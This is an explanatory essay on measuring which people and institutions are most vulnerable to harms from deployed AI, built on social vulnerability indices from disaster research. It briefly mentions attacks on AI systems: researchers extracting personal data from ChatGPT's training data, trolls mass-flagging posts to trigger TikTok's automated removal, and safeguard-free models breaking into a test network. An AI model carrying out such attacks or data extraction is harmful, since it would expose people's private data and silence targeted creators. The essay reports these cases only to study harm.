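# Measuring which populations and institutions are most vulnerable to harms from deployed AI

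## What vulnerability means in hazards research

Vulnerability is the tendency of a person, group or institution to suffer harm when a danger reaches them. Geographers have studied it in floods, storms and earthquakes since the 1970s. They combine figures on income, age, housing and similar conditions into one score for each county or neighborhood, and emergency planners use the scores to see where a disaster would do the most harm. AI systems already in use can also harm some people and organizations far more than others, so the geographers' method is an obvious way to try to identify them. Whether it works for AI depends first on what the scores measure.

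Suppose two 78-year-old widows on the same street each get a call on the same morning from a fraudster who has used software to clone her grandson's voice and asks for bail money. Both believe the call and tell their banks to send as much as they can. The first woman's bank caps same-day transfers and holds the payment for review. By lunchtime her daughter has reached the real grandson and the bank has cancelled the transfer, so she has lost a day but no money. The second woman keeps all her savings in one account without a cap. Her family lives abroad and does not answer her calls, the money leaves within the hour, and her bank refuses a refund.

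The *hazard* is the event or system that can cause harm, here a voice-cloning system used by a fraudster. *Exposure* is how much people, an institution or a place come into contact with the hazard, by choice or not. Both women answered the phone, so their exposure was the same. *Sensitivity* is how much harm that contact causes. Someone who keeps all their money in an account with no transfer limit can lose it all through one mistaken instruction. *Adaptive capacity* is the means to avoid, absorb, contest or recover from the harm, such as a daughter who answers her phone, a bank that holds suspicious payments, or a right to a refund and the knowledge of how to claim it.

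Sensitivity and adaptive capacity overlap. Money in a second account, for example, limits how much its owner can lose in one scam call and also helps them recover. *Applying IPCC 2014 framework for hazard-specific vulnerability assessment under climate change* (Sharma and Ravindranath, 2019) offers a workable rule for separating the two. It treats sensitivity as the first effect of a dose of the hazard, before anyone responds, and adaptive capacity as whatever then reduces that effect.

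*Social vulnerability* means the social and economic conditions that make some groups suffer more than others from the same hazard. The difference between the two widows becomes a difference between groups if banks in poorer districts more often lack payment holds, or if older migrants more often have no relative within reach.

These definitions are wider than the ones disaster agencies use. The *Annex II Glossary* (2022) of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, restricts hazards to physical events and trends. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*, a guide on a United Nations information site, defines people and assets as exposed if they are in a hazard-prone area. A phone scam isn't confined to such an area, so exposure to AI harms has to be defined by contact instead of location, and contact is much harder to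 map.

Disaster researchers join the parts in a short formula, which PreventionWeb gives as a product:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

As an invented example, suppose a fraud ring is certain to target the town this year (hazard = 1) and reaches one household in fifty (exposure = 0.02). A call costs the first widow 0.5% of her savings on average and the second 60%. Their expected losses for the year are then 0.01% and 1.2% of their savings. The second share is 120 times the first, entirely because the second widow is more vulnerable. If the ring never calls her, her risk from this hazard is zero, however vulnerable she is.

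The multiplication sign is a convention. *Disaster risk* (2017), from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), says only that risk is a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity, with capacity as a separate fourth term. Multiplying town-wide averages also gives the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. Unlike a river flood, a fraudster may target people who live alone, and the average loss is then higher than average exposure times average vulnerability.

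### From levees to social conditions

The idea that society shares the blame for disasters goes back at least to 1756, when Rousseau suggested to Voltaire that Lisbon's crowding had added to the toll of the previous year's earthquake. Governments nevertheless spent much of the twentieth century trying to control the physical hazards. After a series of floods on the Mississippi, the US Congress passed the Flood Control Act of 1936, which authorized the Army Corps of Engineers to build dams, dikes and levees. The geographer Gilbert White argued in 1945 for a broader range of adjustments, including evacuation, zoning, building codes and insurance. He and his successors then studied why people settle in dangerous places and how they judge the danger. *Social Vulnerability* (Burton, Rufat and Tate, 2018) describes the hazard as still central to this tradition.

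Losses kept rising despite the engineering. In 1976 Phil O'Keefe, Ken Westgate and Ben Wisner helped to reverse the usual explanation by arguing that social and economic conditions cause disasters, while the flood or earthquake is the trigger. This explains why people with much the same exposure can suffer very different losses, which the older approach handled badly. In 1983 Kenneth Hewitt continued the criticism, including of some of his own earlier work, and objected that researchers were treating disasters as freak events outside ordinary social life.

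Economists and geographers then tried to specify which conditions matter. Amartya Sen's 1981 work contributed the idea of *entitlements*, the goods and resources that a person can legally command through labor, production, trade or transfer. A right to a refund from one's bank is an entitlement in this sense, and the second widow had none. In 1994 Piers Blaikie and colleagues used the Pressure and Release model to arrange the causes in a sequence. Root causes, such as the distribution of power and resources, work through dynamic pressures to produce unsafe conditions in a particular place, and disaster follows when a hazard meets those conditions. For the scam call, the root cause might be a legal rule that leaves fraud losses with the customer. Branch closures that push older customers onto the telephone would be a dynamic pressure, and the uncapped account would be an unsafe condition.

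The sequence is good at explaining a disaster after the fact. According to Burton and colleagues, critics complained that it pays too little attention to the physical side of disasters and is hard to quantify. Root causes, for example, have no obvious measure in census data.

Susan Cutter's 1996 hazards-of-place model was easier to measure. In this model, the likelihood of a hazard and the steps a community has taken to reduce it determine a place's hazard potential. Geography (elevation, distance from the threat) filters that potential to produce biophysical vulnerability, and the social fabric (income, housing, experience of past disasters, ability to cope) filters it to produce social vulnerability. The two combine into the vulnerability of the place, which in turn affects future risk and precautions. In an early application, published in 2000, Cutter and colleagues mapped past hazard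 events in Georgetown County, South Carolina, mapped a social index from census data, and added the two maps together.

The approach tends to leave out conditions that are hard to count, such as the strength of social ties, and conditions that hardly vary across the mapped area, such as the quality of government. *Social Vulnerability to Environmental Hazards* (Cutter, Boruff and Shirley, 2003) used only the social half of the model to build the Social Vulnerability Index (SoVI) for US counties.

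### Whether exposure belongs inside vulnerability

Researchers have never settled on one definition of vulnerability, and the disagreement that matters most for measurement is whether to include exposure. Hill and Cutter (2001), in *Methods for Determining Disaster Proneness*, define vulnerability in terms of both exposure to hazards and the capacity to recover. The IPCC (2007) also includes exposure, defining vulnerability as a function of exposure, sensitivity and adaptive capacity. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) leaves exposure out and refers only to conditions that make people, assets or systems more susceptible to a hazard's impacts.

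The IPCC stopped treating exposure as part of vulnerability in its 2012 special report on extreme events, and it kept the new definition in 2014. Neil Adger of the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research objected in the published review comments on a draft of the 2012 report, saying that government readers knew a definition in which exposure was a key component. The published reply was that the new definition was a conscious choice for the whole report.

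*Linking IPCC AR4 & AR5 frameworks for assessing vulnerability and risk* (2020) ranked sub-districts of the Indian Bengal Delta under both frameworks. Basanti was the most vulnerable under the older AR4 framework, while Gosaba stood out as highly exposed to risk under AR5. The rankings measure slightly different things, since AR4 produces a vulnerability score and AR5 a risk score. Still, an agency with funds for only one sub-district could have picked a different one depending on which framework it used.

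From here on, vulnerability means sensitivity combined with a lack of adaptive capacity, and it excludes exposure. One reason to keep them separate is that anyone who includes exposure in vulnerability and then multiplies by exposure counts it twice. Exposure and sensitivity also have different remedies. A phone company that blocks fraudulent calls reduces exposure, while a bank that caps transfers reduces sensitivity. Exposure to AI can also jump within a week when a company or ministry switches on a new system, while the savings and legal rights of the people it reaches stay the same.

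Sharma and Ravindranath favor the separation for a related reason. An analyst who includes exposure must first forecast the hazard, from past events or from models, and any errors in the forecast affect the result. An analyst who leaves exposure out can start from weaknesses that exist now. But Sharma and Ravindranath say the indicators must still suit the hazard. Fishing families' distance from the shore affects their vulnerability to a sea surge but not to competition from mechanized fishing boats. Lack of irrigation matters in a drought but not in unseasonal rain. They warn that a general assessment covering many hazards is likely to distort priorities.

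Other researchers take a broader view. Hewitt and Ian Burton argued in 1971 for studying all the hazards of a place together, and researchers in the tradition of O'Keefe, Westgate and Wisner regard vulnerability as an underlying condition that many different stresses can reveal. For AI, it seems safer to start with the narrower view and treat vulnerability to each harm separately. A cap on transfers protects against scams that use a cloned voice but does nothing for a man whose disability benefit an automated system has wrongly stopped. Yet savings, a person to call and a workable right of appeal would help in both cases. A general index of vulnerability to AI would be worth building only if such common conditions explain a good deal of that vulnerability, which is an empirical question.

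### Indicators, indices and incidents

Researchers cannot observe vulnerability directly, so they use *indicators*, measurable quantities that each represent one part of it, such as the share of people over 75 who live alone. A *composite index* scales, weights and combines several indicators into one score. The IPCC describes the components of a climate vulnerability index as indicators "assumed to represent vulnerability". Testing that assumption requires records of actual harm. For AI, the nearest equivalent of a flood-damage record is the *AI incident*, a recorded event in which someone alleges that an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. Several public databases collect these incidents. They might well include the second widow's loss, but almost certainly not the first widow's lost day.

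### Traits and situations

Most indicators of social vulnerability describe people's traits, such as age, sex, race or income. Cutter and colleagues use census data on such traits, but they attribute the harm to situations that often go with the traits rather than to the traits themselves. They include women because lower wages, care duties and the kinds of jobs women hold slow recovery. They include race and ethnicity because of language and cultural barriers to disaster funds and because of where people end up living. They include renters partly because renters often lack information about financial aid.

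PreventionWeb notes that women, children, older people, disabled people and migrants are often, but not always, more vulnerable. Most census tables would not distinguish the two widows. Averages for a place can also hide vulnerable people. Research from the 1990s found that homeless people in Tokyo, then among the richest cities in the world, were far more vulnerable to earthquakes than the average resident, and the government's emergency plans had overlooked them. Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to infer individuals' vulnerability from area averages, because a relationship that holds between areas need not hold between the people in them.

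Situations also change. A cyclone in 1970 killed perhaps half a million people in what is now Bangladesh, whereas storms in 2020 and 2021 killed dozens, according to *When disaster strikes* in Engelsberg Ideas. Extensive work on awareness, evacuation and shelters took place in between. The coast still lies in the path of cyclones, and the main change was in people's ability to get out of the way. No two storms are alike, so the comparison is not an experiment, but such a large fall in deaths is hard to attribute to weather.

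Researchers also disagree about who is responsible for people's vulnerability. Hill and Cutter wrote that people create their own vulnerability, largely through their decisions and actions, though they also listed economic, historic and political processes that limit a group's ability to cope. *Disaster vulnerability by demographics?* emphasizes those processes, arguing that society sets people up to be harmed and that many live in dangerous places because they have no alternative. The scam call involved both personal decisions and circumstances beyond the victim's control. The second widow chose to keep her savings in one account, but she had no say in her bank's refund policy, which may have cost her more.

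Calling people vulnerable can harm them. Faas (2016) reports a criticism, originally from the historian Greg Bankoff, that describing whole regions of the world as vulnerable can make them seem unsafe and backward, and so justify endless intervention in the lives of marginal populations. A bank that treats being over 75 as a fixed defect might bar older customers from telephone transfers altogether. If it instead treated age as a rough sign of a customer's situation, it could offer a payment hold and a second contact person, and those customers would still be able to use their money.

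An index that treats vulnerability as a situation needs to date its scores, partly because harm itself changes the situation. A disaster can impoverish people who were not poor before. A year after the call, the second widow has no savings to absorb a rent increase, let alone another fraud. The original SoVI, published in 2003, relied mainly on data from around 1990. A lag that long may be tolerable for data on housing stock, but not for data on a bank's transfer limits, which can change overnight.

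## How a social vulnerability index is built

SoVI combines census figures into one number for each US county, and many later indices follow its method. The arithmetic is routine, but the analyst has to make several choices that it doesn't determine. One of them, whether a factor gets a plus or a minus sign, can move a place from one end of the ranking to the other.

### From census tables to factors

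Cutter and colleagues started with more than 250 variables for all 3,141 US counties. After testing for variables that largely repeated one another, they kept 85. They converted these to percentages, amounts per person or densities per square mile, so that a county would not score high merely for being large, and ended with 42. The 42 include per capita income, mobile homes, the number of physicians and the Democratic share of the 1992 presidential vote. Choosing the variables was the first judgement in building the index. Cutter and colleagues thought social scientists broadly agreed on the conditions that matter, such as a lack of resources or political power, but not on which variables should represent them.

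The statistical procedure needs a figure in every cell, so the analyst must also decide how to fill gaps. Cutter and colleagues entered zeros to keep every county in the analysis, so a county missing its poverty figure was treated as having no poor people. They accepted that this would probably understate vulnerability in the affected counties, most of them in Alaska and Hawaii. *The SoVI® Recipe* (2016), later instructions from the index's makers at the University of South Carolina, uses the variable's average instead, which treats the county as typical on that measure.

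Incomes in dollars and mobile homes in percent are not comparable, so the recipe next converts every variable to a *z-score*:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is the county's figure, μ is the mean of all counties and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely counties spread around the mean. If the mean poverty rate is 17% and the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, a county with a rate of 33% has a z-score of 2.

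*Principal component analysis* then replaces the many correlated variables with a few uncorrelated combinations of them. County figures overlap a great deal. Where incomes are high, for example, rents and house prices usually are too. The analysis first finds the weighted sum of the 42 standardized variables that varies most from county to county:

Component 1 = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₄₂z₄₂

The squared weights must add up to one, because larger weights would otherwise increase the variance without limit. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and each later component is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones. There are as many components as variables, but the later ones carry little information.

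Choosing how many components to keep is also a judgement. Each standardized variable has a variance of 1, so a component whose variance (its *eigenvalue*) exceeds 1 accounts for more variance than a single variable does. Cutter and colleagues used that threshold and a visible break in a plot of the eigenvalues to settle on 11 components, which account for 76.4% of the variance in the 42 census variables. This percentage does not measure how well the index explains disaster losses, which played no part in the calculation.

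Raw components are hard to interpret because many variables contribute a little to each. Cutter and colleagues therefore applied a *varimax rotation*, which redistributes the variance among the components without changing the total, so that each variable tends to correlate strongly with one component and weakly with the others. They called the rotated components factors.

A *factor loading* is the correlation between one variable and one factor. Per capita income has a loading of 0.87 on the first factor. The square of that is 0.76, so the factor accounts for about three quarters of the variation in income between counties. The analyst names each factor after the variables with large loadings, usually those above 0.7 or below −0.7. Cutter and colleagues arrived at these 11:

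| Factor | Share of variance | Dominant variable | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal wealth | 12.4% | Per capita income | 0.87 |
| Age | 11.9% | Median age | −0.90 |
| Density of the built environment | 11.2% | Commercial establishments per square mile | 0.98 |
| Single-sector economic dependence | 8.6% | Employment in extractive industries | 0.80 |
| Housing stock and tenancy | 7.0% | Mobile homes | −0.75 |
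| Race (African American) | 6.9% | African American share | 0.80 |
| Ethnicity (Hispanic) | 4.2% | Hispanic share | 0.89 |
| Ethnicity (Native American) | 4.1% | Native American share | 0.75 |
| Race (Asian) | 3.9% | Asian share | 0.71 |
| Occupation | 3.2% | Employment in services | 0.76 |
| Infrastructure dependence | 2.9% | Employment in transport, communications and utilities | 0.77 |

The factor names are interpretations. The sixth factor, for instance, also correlates highly with the share of households headed by women, so another analyst might have named it after family structure. A county official reading the results would then have thought of childcare before race.

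### The sign of a factor

The analyst has to choose which end of each factor means more vulnerability, because principal component analysis does not determine this. Reversing the sign of every weight leaves a component's variance unchanged, so one program may return a factor that rises with wealth and another may return the same factor falling with wealth. Where necessary, the analyst multiplies the factor by −1. In the index's 2010–14 version, high house values, rents and incomes all load positively on the wealth factor, so the University of South Carolina reverses it to count wealth as lowering vulnerability. Cutter and colleagues noted that rich communities recover faster, which supports this choice, but also have more to lose.

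Age is harder to score because children and birth rates load positively on the 2003 age factor, while people over 65 and Social Security recipients load negatively. Cutter and colleagues regard both the young and the old as especially vulnerable, so either sign would be wrong for one group. Where a factor was ambiguous, they used its absolute value, which gives a high score to counties at either extreme. They don't list the factors they treated this way, but age fits the description. Even then, a county with unusually many children and unusually many old people scores low because it lands near the middle of the factor.

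The published SoVI scores show the effect of this rule. Each factor averages zero across all counties, so a sum of signed factors would also average zero. The scores average 1.54, roughly what two factors would add if their absolute values were used.

The sign given to a factor also applies to every variable in it. In the 2010–14 version, the share of Asian residents has a loading of 0.68 on the wealth factor, which is reversed, so a larger Asian share lowers a county's score. In 2003, the Asian share had its own factor and helped raise the score of at least one county. Renters have a loading of −0.71 on the 2010–14 age factor, which gets a plus sign, so more renters lower the score through that factor. Yet Cutter and colleagues had included renters because they expected renters to suffer more.

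### Adding the factors

The last step is a sum:

SoVI = s₁F₁ + s₂F₂ + … + s₁₁F₁₁

F is the county's score on a factor, and s is +1 or −1. For an ambiguous factor, the absolute value of F replaces the signed score. Cutter and colleagues did not weight the factors because they saw no defensible way to choose the weights.

Because the factors are added without weights, the wealth factor and the infrastructure factor count equally, even though the first accounts for about as much variance as five of the original variables and the second for little more than one. The infrastructure factor, the smallest of the 11, was enough to put Benton County in Washington State among the five most vulnerable counties. The county, home of the Hanford nuclear site, scored high on that factor because of its public debt and its many jobs in utilities.

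Scores ran from −9.6 to 49.5, with a standard deviation of 3.38. Cutter and colleagues labeled the 393 counties more than one standard deviation above the mean as most vulnerable. Manhattan ranked first, about 14 standard deviations above the mean, largely because of the density of its buildings. Density also put the Bronx and San Francisco in the top five. Kalawao, Hawaii, a former leprosy settlement, ranked second. It had fewer than 200 residents, many of them old, poor, and Asian or Native Hawaiian. Yellowstone National Park in Montana, Poquoson in Virginia and Los Alamos in New Mexico were among the least vulnerable.

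Manhattan's position is hard to accept as a finding about social vulnerability. Dense building puts more property in the path of a hazard, which is closer to exposure as defined earlier. The University of South Carolina seems to have dropped building density, since none of the eight factors in the 2010–14 version measures it. The current index uses 29 variables that the university's researchers selected.

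### The CDC's percentile ranks

The CDC's index (CDC SVI) does without factor analysis. Flanagan, Gregory and colleagues (2011), in *A Social Vulnerability Index for Disaster Management*, chose 15 census variables and sorted them into four domains: socioeconomic status, household composition and disability, minority status and language, and housing and transportation. They scored census tracts, subdivisions of counties that generally have between 1,500 and 8,000 people. For each variable they ranked all 65,081 inhabited tracts and converted the rank to a percentile:

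Percentile rank = (Rank − 1) / (N − 1)

N is the number of tracts. The least vulnerable tract on a variable has rank 1 and scores 0, and the most vulnerable scores 1.

The analyst has to choose a direction here as well, but for each variable separately. Flanagan and colleagues assumed that higher figures meant more vulnerability for every variable except per capita income, which they ranked in reverse. These choices are easier to check than the sign of a factor, but the CDC and its sister agency for toxic substances, which publish the index jointly as CDC/ATSDR, found that they had ranked income the wrong way round in their dataset for 2000. The error also distorted the overall scores, and it lasted from October 2022 to January 2026.

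The 2022 version has 16 variables in four themes. CDC/ATSDR adds the percentile ranks within each theme, adds the four theme sums, and ranks the totals to produce the overall score. Flanagan and colleagues added the four domain rankings rather than the sums, so a domain with two variables counted as much as one with five. Racial and ethnic minority status is now a theme with a single variable, so it makes up one sixteenth of the total rather than the quarter it would make up under the original rule. The database also lists households without an internet subscription but doesn't use that figure in the score.

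When a tract's ranks are summed, low ranks can offset high ones. Flanagan and colleagues therefore also counted each tract's *flags*, the variables on which it is at or above the 90th percentile. The flag count and the overall score correlate at 0.58, so they often identify the same tracts, but some tracts with a moderate score have several flags.

A percentile rank also depends on the comparison group. In the 2018 data, Fulton County was 117th of Georgia's 159 counties in the state ranking, but 125th when CDC/ATSDR ordered the same counties by their national scores. A tract's score can likewise rise between versions because other tracts improved, even if the tract itself has not changed.

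### One tract under both methods

Suppose the two widows live in a census tract popular with retired people, and an index uses only four indicators. All the figures are invented.

| Indicator | This tract | Mean of all tracts | Standard deviation (points) | z-score | Percentile rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income below 150% of the poverty line | 14% | 20% | 12 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| Adults without a high school diploma | 6.5% | 11% | 9 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
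| Aged 65 or over | 41% | 17% | 8 | +3.0 | 0.99 |
| Aged 17 or under | 10% | 22% | 6 | −2.0 | 0.03 |

Under the CDC method, the first two indicators add up to 0.80 and the two age indicators to 1.02. The total of 1.82 is a little below the 2.00 of an average tract, so this tract ranks slightly below the middle. Its high share of older people and low share of children almost cancel out. The tract gets one flag, for its share of people aged 65 or over.

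For the SoVI method, suppose that poverty and lack of a diploma have a correlation of 0.62 across all tracts, that the two age shares have a correlation of −0.62, and that the other pairs are uncorrelated. Principal component analysis with a varimax rotation then gives two factors, hardship and age, with loadings of 0.9 or −0.9. The tract's factor scores are:

Hardship = (−0.5 − 0.5) / 1.8 = −0.56

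Age = (3.0 + 2.0) / 1.8 = 2.78

Dividing by 1.8 gives each factor a standard deviation of 1. The age score adds the two z-scores' distances from the mean because a high share of old people and a low share of children both indicate an older population.

If the analyst decides that an older population is more vulnerable, the age factor gets a plus sign and the tract scores 2.22, which is 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and would put it in the most vulnerable class on the 2003 scale. If the analyst is thinking of children instead and gives the factor a minus sign, the same tract scores −3.33, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the mean and in the least vulnerable class.

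Extreme figures affect z-scores much more than percentile ranks. If 65% of residents were 65 or over instead of 41%, the z-score would double to 6 and the SoVI total would rise from 2.22 to 3.89, but the percentile rank could rise by only 0.01. Manhattan could not have stood 14 standard deviations above the mean on a scale of percentile ranks. However, percentile ranks can exaggerate small differences. Where thousands of tracts have nearly the same figure, a difference of half a point can change a tract's rank substantially.

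### Newer variants

SoVI's factors are weighted sums, which capture only straight-line relations between variables. For example, renting might go with wealth in a city center but with poverty in a small town, and a single loading cannot represent both. In *Methodological Improvements in Social Vulnerability Index Construction Reinforce Role of Wealth*, Paul, Reid and colleagues (2023) tested whether this matters by fitting an *autoencoder* to US data. An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress many variables into a few numbers and then reconstruct the originals from them with as little error as possible. It can combine variables in ways that a weighted sum cannot.

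Paul and colleagues then grouped the counties into four clusters. High incomes, graduate degrees and high rents marked one cluster, while low incomes, mobile homes and a lack of high school diplomas marked another. Much the same themes had dominated the principal component analysis. Paul and colleagues point out that the two outputs are not directly comparable, but the similarity suggests that the straight-line assumption introduces little error with US census data. An autoencoder does not settle the question of sign, because someone still has to decide which clusters are vulnerable.

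The choice of variables also had a limited effect on the results. Paul and colleagues built two indices for each of eight countries, one with variables chosen to match the concepts in the 2003 SoVI and one with every available variable on the same subjects (304 in Nepal). Depending on the country, between 71% and 93% of areas were in the same vulnerability band in both indices. The dominant component was most often household assets, though in the United States it was income. This stability is reassuring, but it doesn't show that either index correctly identifies who suffers harm.

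UNDP's *Digital Social Vulnerability Index* (2023), from the United Nations Development Programme, sounds like a measure of harm from digital technology. In fact "digital" describes the method, which automates the calculation and uses machine learning to fill gaps in the map. The index draws on household surveys that record where the interviews took place, such as 15,000 interviews at 715 locations in Albania. In Tajikistan, principal component analysis reduced 44 variables to seven components with about 78% of the variance. The score is then:

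Score = Σ [variance share × Σ (indicator × sign × loading)]

The inner sum covers the strongly loaded indicators in one component, and the outer sum covers the components. Unlike SoVI, this formula gives each indicator its own sign, which a specialist on the country can set or the analyst can take from the literature. The indicators for renters and Asian residents, for example, then don't take their sign from the other indicators in the same factor. Specialists also have to rank answers that have no natural order, such as whether a family cooks with wood or gas.

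The formula also uses weights, which UNDP chose because the weighted scores correlated better with map data such as night-time lights and driving times to a bank. The better correlation makes the scores easier to predict from a map, but it isn't evidence that they identify vulnerable people more accurately.

UNDP wants scores for places that the surveys did not reach, so it trained several models to estimate the score from satellite and map data, at a resolution of a few hundred meters. A neural network classified test locations correctly 59% of the time with three classes and 41% of the time with five. UNDP judged this accuracy too low and had better results with regression models. A detailed map like this can look more certain than it is, because most of its points are predicted scores, and the score itself measures vulnerability only indirectly.

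In all four countries that UNDP tested, cities scored as less vulnerable than the countryside, whereas the 2003 SoVI ranked Manhattan most vulnerable. The countries are very different, but so are the indicators, and UNDP's choices about whether each indicator raises or lowers vulnerability suit its own purpose. In the Albanian version, having a telephone and having a bank account both count as lowering vulnerability. That is reasonable for a flood, since a phone can bring a warning and money in a bank is safe from the water, but the fraudster who called the two widows relied on their having both.

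## Choosing indicators when the hazard is an AI system

Analysts building an index of vulnerability to AI can't reuse the indicators from hazards research unchanged. They have to explain how each one makes harm from AI more or less likely, because AI systems differ enough from floods that many of the original explanations no longer hold.

### Where the comparison with floods fails

Most AI harms can't be mapped by location the way flood risk can. A disabled man's address, for instance, affects how a benefits algorithm treats him only because it determines which state runs his program. This weakens the case for some familiar indicators. CDC/ATSDR's *EJI Indicators*, the documentation for a US index of environmental burdens, includes minority status because minority populations are more likely to live near hazardous waste sites and more likely to have poor health. The first reason is irrelevant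 to measuring vulnerability to AI scam calls.

A few AI systems do stay in one place, but their harms may spread beyond it. In 2016 the Chicago police began using ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts officers. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an evaluation of the following six years. It found that the alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, and that the police then took longer to reach people who had called 911. Those callers had never used ShotSpotter, and most had probably never heard of it.

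Many people harmed by an AI system are not its users. The women and girls who appear in fake nude images did not open the app that made the images. A household without an internet connection is safe from chatbots, but software at a government office may still decide whether that household gets food assistance. Internet use is therefore a poor general measure of exposure. One system can also affect many people at once. A biased landlord or caseworker affects a few hundred people at most, as an article on the news site Common Dreams points out, while an error in a state's software can affect everyone in the program.

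An attacker, unlike a river, can look for the easiest victim. Hoffmann describes trolls who flagged posts by minority creators on TikTok in large numbers, because they knew that enough flags would make the platform's software remove a post whether or not it broke a rule. When attackers choose their victims in this way, exposure rises with vulnerability, and the average loss is:

Average loss = average exposure × average vulnerability + covariance

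The covariance measures how much exposure and vulnerability vary together. Suppose half the residents of a town would lose 60% of their savings to a scam call, like the second widow, and the other half would lose 0.5%, like the first. If a fraud ring calls 2% of residents at random, the average loss across the town is 0.6% of savings. If it makes the same number of calls but only to the more vulnerable half, the average loss doubles to 1.2%. If an analyst publishes a detailed map of vulnerable households, the ring can also use it to choose whom to call.

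Exposure to AI also brings benefits. The title of Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout—If Deployed Carefully* (2026) gives one example, from Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes. If an index counts all contact with AI as dangerous, a family that gets coverage a month sooner because of AI will look worse off. It is safer to count only contact that can cause the harm being measured, such as a decision that can stop a payment.

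### A hazard that changes within months

Census data suit social conditions that change slowly. The CDC's index for 2022 uses survey answers that the Census Bureau collected from 2018 to 2022. This can be too slow even for natural hazards. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) argues that analysts update such indices too rarely to help during a disaster. The problem is greater for AI because the hazard itself can change more in one year than a census tract does in ten.

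In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that a model had completed AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network for the first time. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt to break into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reported that the two newer OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

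AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show what a criminal could do today with a public chatbot. But safeguards may only delay criminals' access to these capabilities. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls, were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks in AISI's 2025 tests. Its later tests found smaller gaps, though AISI cautions that they don't predict how soon open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

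In April, following standard security advice would have been a good indicator that a rural clinic's computer network had low sensitivity to an attack run by AI. By December, although nothing about the clinic or its neighborhood had changed, this indicator no longer reliably separated safe networks from unsafe ones, at least against these two models without safeguards. The clinic's ability to restore its patient records from a backup had become more important.

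The pace is hard to forecast. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every eight months. Three months later it revised the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks completed with 80% reliability, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that newer models have since advanced faster than that estimate predicted too. A tract's census figures draw on five years of survey answers, and at 4.7 months per doubling, task length would double more than 12 times in that period.

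Census data remain useful because slower-changing conditions, such as savings and legal rights, will still matter when the next model comes out. Analysts can update indicators of these conditions every year or two and keep a separate, dated set for whatever depends on the current systems, such as which agencies use them and which defenses still work.

### One index for all harms, or one for each

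Hoffmann identified six mechanisms of harm from more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection compiled mainly from media reports. Hoffmann then checked the mechanisms against a random sample of 200. Three mechanisms are intentional (harm by design, misuse, and attacks on AI systems) and three are unintentional (AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm). Integration harm occurs when a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where it is used. The examples in the table below are Hoffmann's, and the last column is an inference from them.

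| Mechanism | Example | What might have limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | Apps that make fake nude images of women and girls | A quick way to get images taken down |
| Misuse | Mass flagging of minority creators on TikTok | Income from outside the platform |
| Attack on an AI system | Researchers made ChatGPT reveal personal details from its training data | Little that the people concerned could do |
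| AI failure | Arkansas software miscalculated home care for disabled people | A lawyer, or relatives able to provide care |
| Failure of human oversight | UK officials cancelled visas after staff accepted a faulty voice check | A right to retake the test or appeal |
| Integration harm | Starbucks scheduling software gave workers irregular hours at short notice | Savings, flexible childcare |

AI failures played a part in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents, more than any other mechanism. Hoffmann concludes that no single approach will prevent all six mechanisms. Better security would not help the Starbucks workers, for example, and better testing would not stop someone who wants to make fake nude images.

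Hoffmann's conclusion is about preventing harm at its source, so it is only a partial argument against a single index of vulnerability. A man who loses his home care needs money, help and a way to appeal, whether the software was wrong, a caseworker trusted it too readily, or the state used a sound program for the wrong purpose. If the same people lack all three resources, one index could identify them whatever caused the harm.

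There is also a political argument for using a single number. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a composite measure of how much power companies, governments, universities and the public have over one another through AI. They argue that indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index have influenced policy because a single measure is easy to understand and compare. But they warn that there may be no common scale on which to add up different dimensions of power. Their index is still a design, and it would measure power rather than harm.

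The main objection to a single index is that the same indicator can raise the risk of one harm and lower the risk of another. Rarely going online protects someone from becoming dependent on a chatbot, but makes it harder to appeal against a benefits decision on a government website. A teenager with a smartphone and no savings has little for a scammer to take, but may be at high risk from a chatbot. The reverse could be true of the second widow. An index that averaged the two harms might give both people middling scores, and neither would get help.

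None of the partial measures published so far covers people's vulnerability to several AI harms at once. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) applies measures of inequality to incident data to rank types of harm. It finds that environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms are the most concentrated. This ranking could help a regulator decide which harms to tackle first, but not whom to protect. *Assessing Socio-Cyber Vulnerability Using Survey and Social Media Data* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores people's vulnerability, but only to online and telephone scams.

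Separate indices for different harms, with a few shared measures of adaptive capacity, still look like the better starting point. If the scores rank people similarly, an agency can combine them later. A single combined score would make it much harder to work out why a district was rated vulnerable.

### Candidate indicators for three harms

Automated benefit decisions, voice-clone fraud and chatbot dependence are a useful set of test cases because they reach people in different ways. Governments impose automated benefit decisions, criminals commit voice-clone fraud, and most people who become dependent on a chatbot chose to use it. *Chatbot dependence* here means finding it hard to cut down on chatbot use that is damaging one's sleep, work or relationships.

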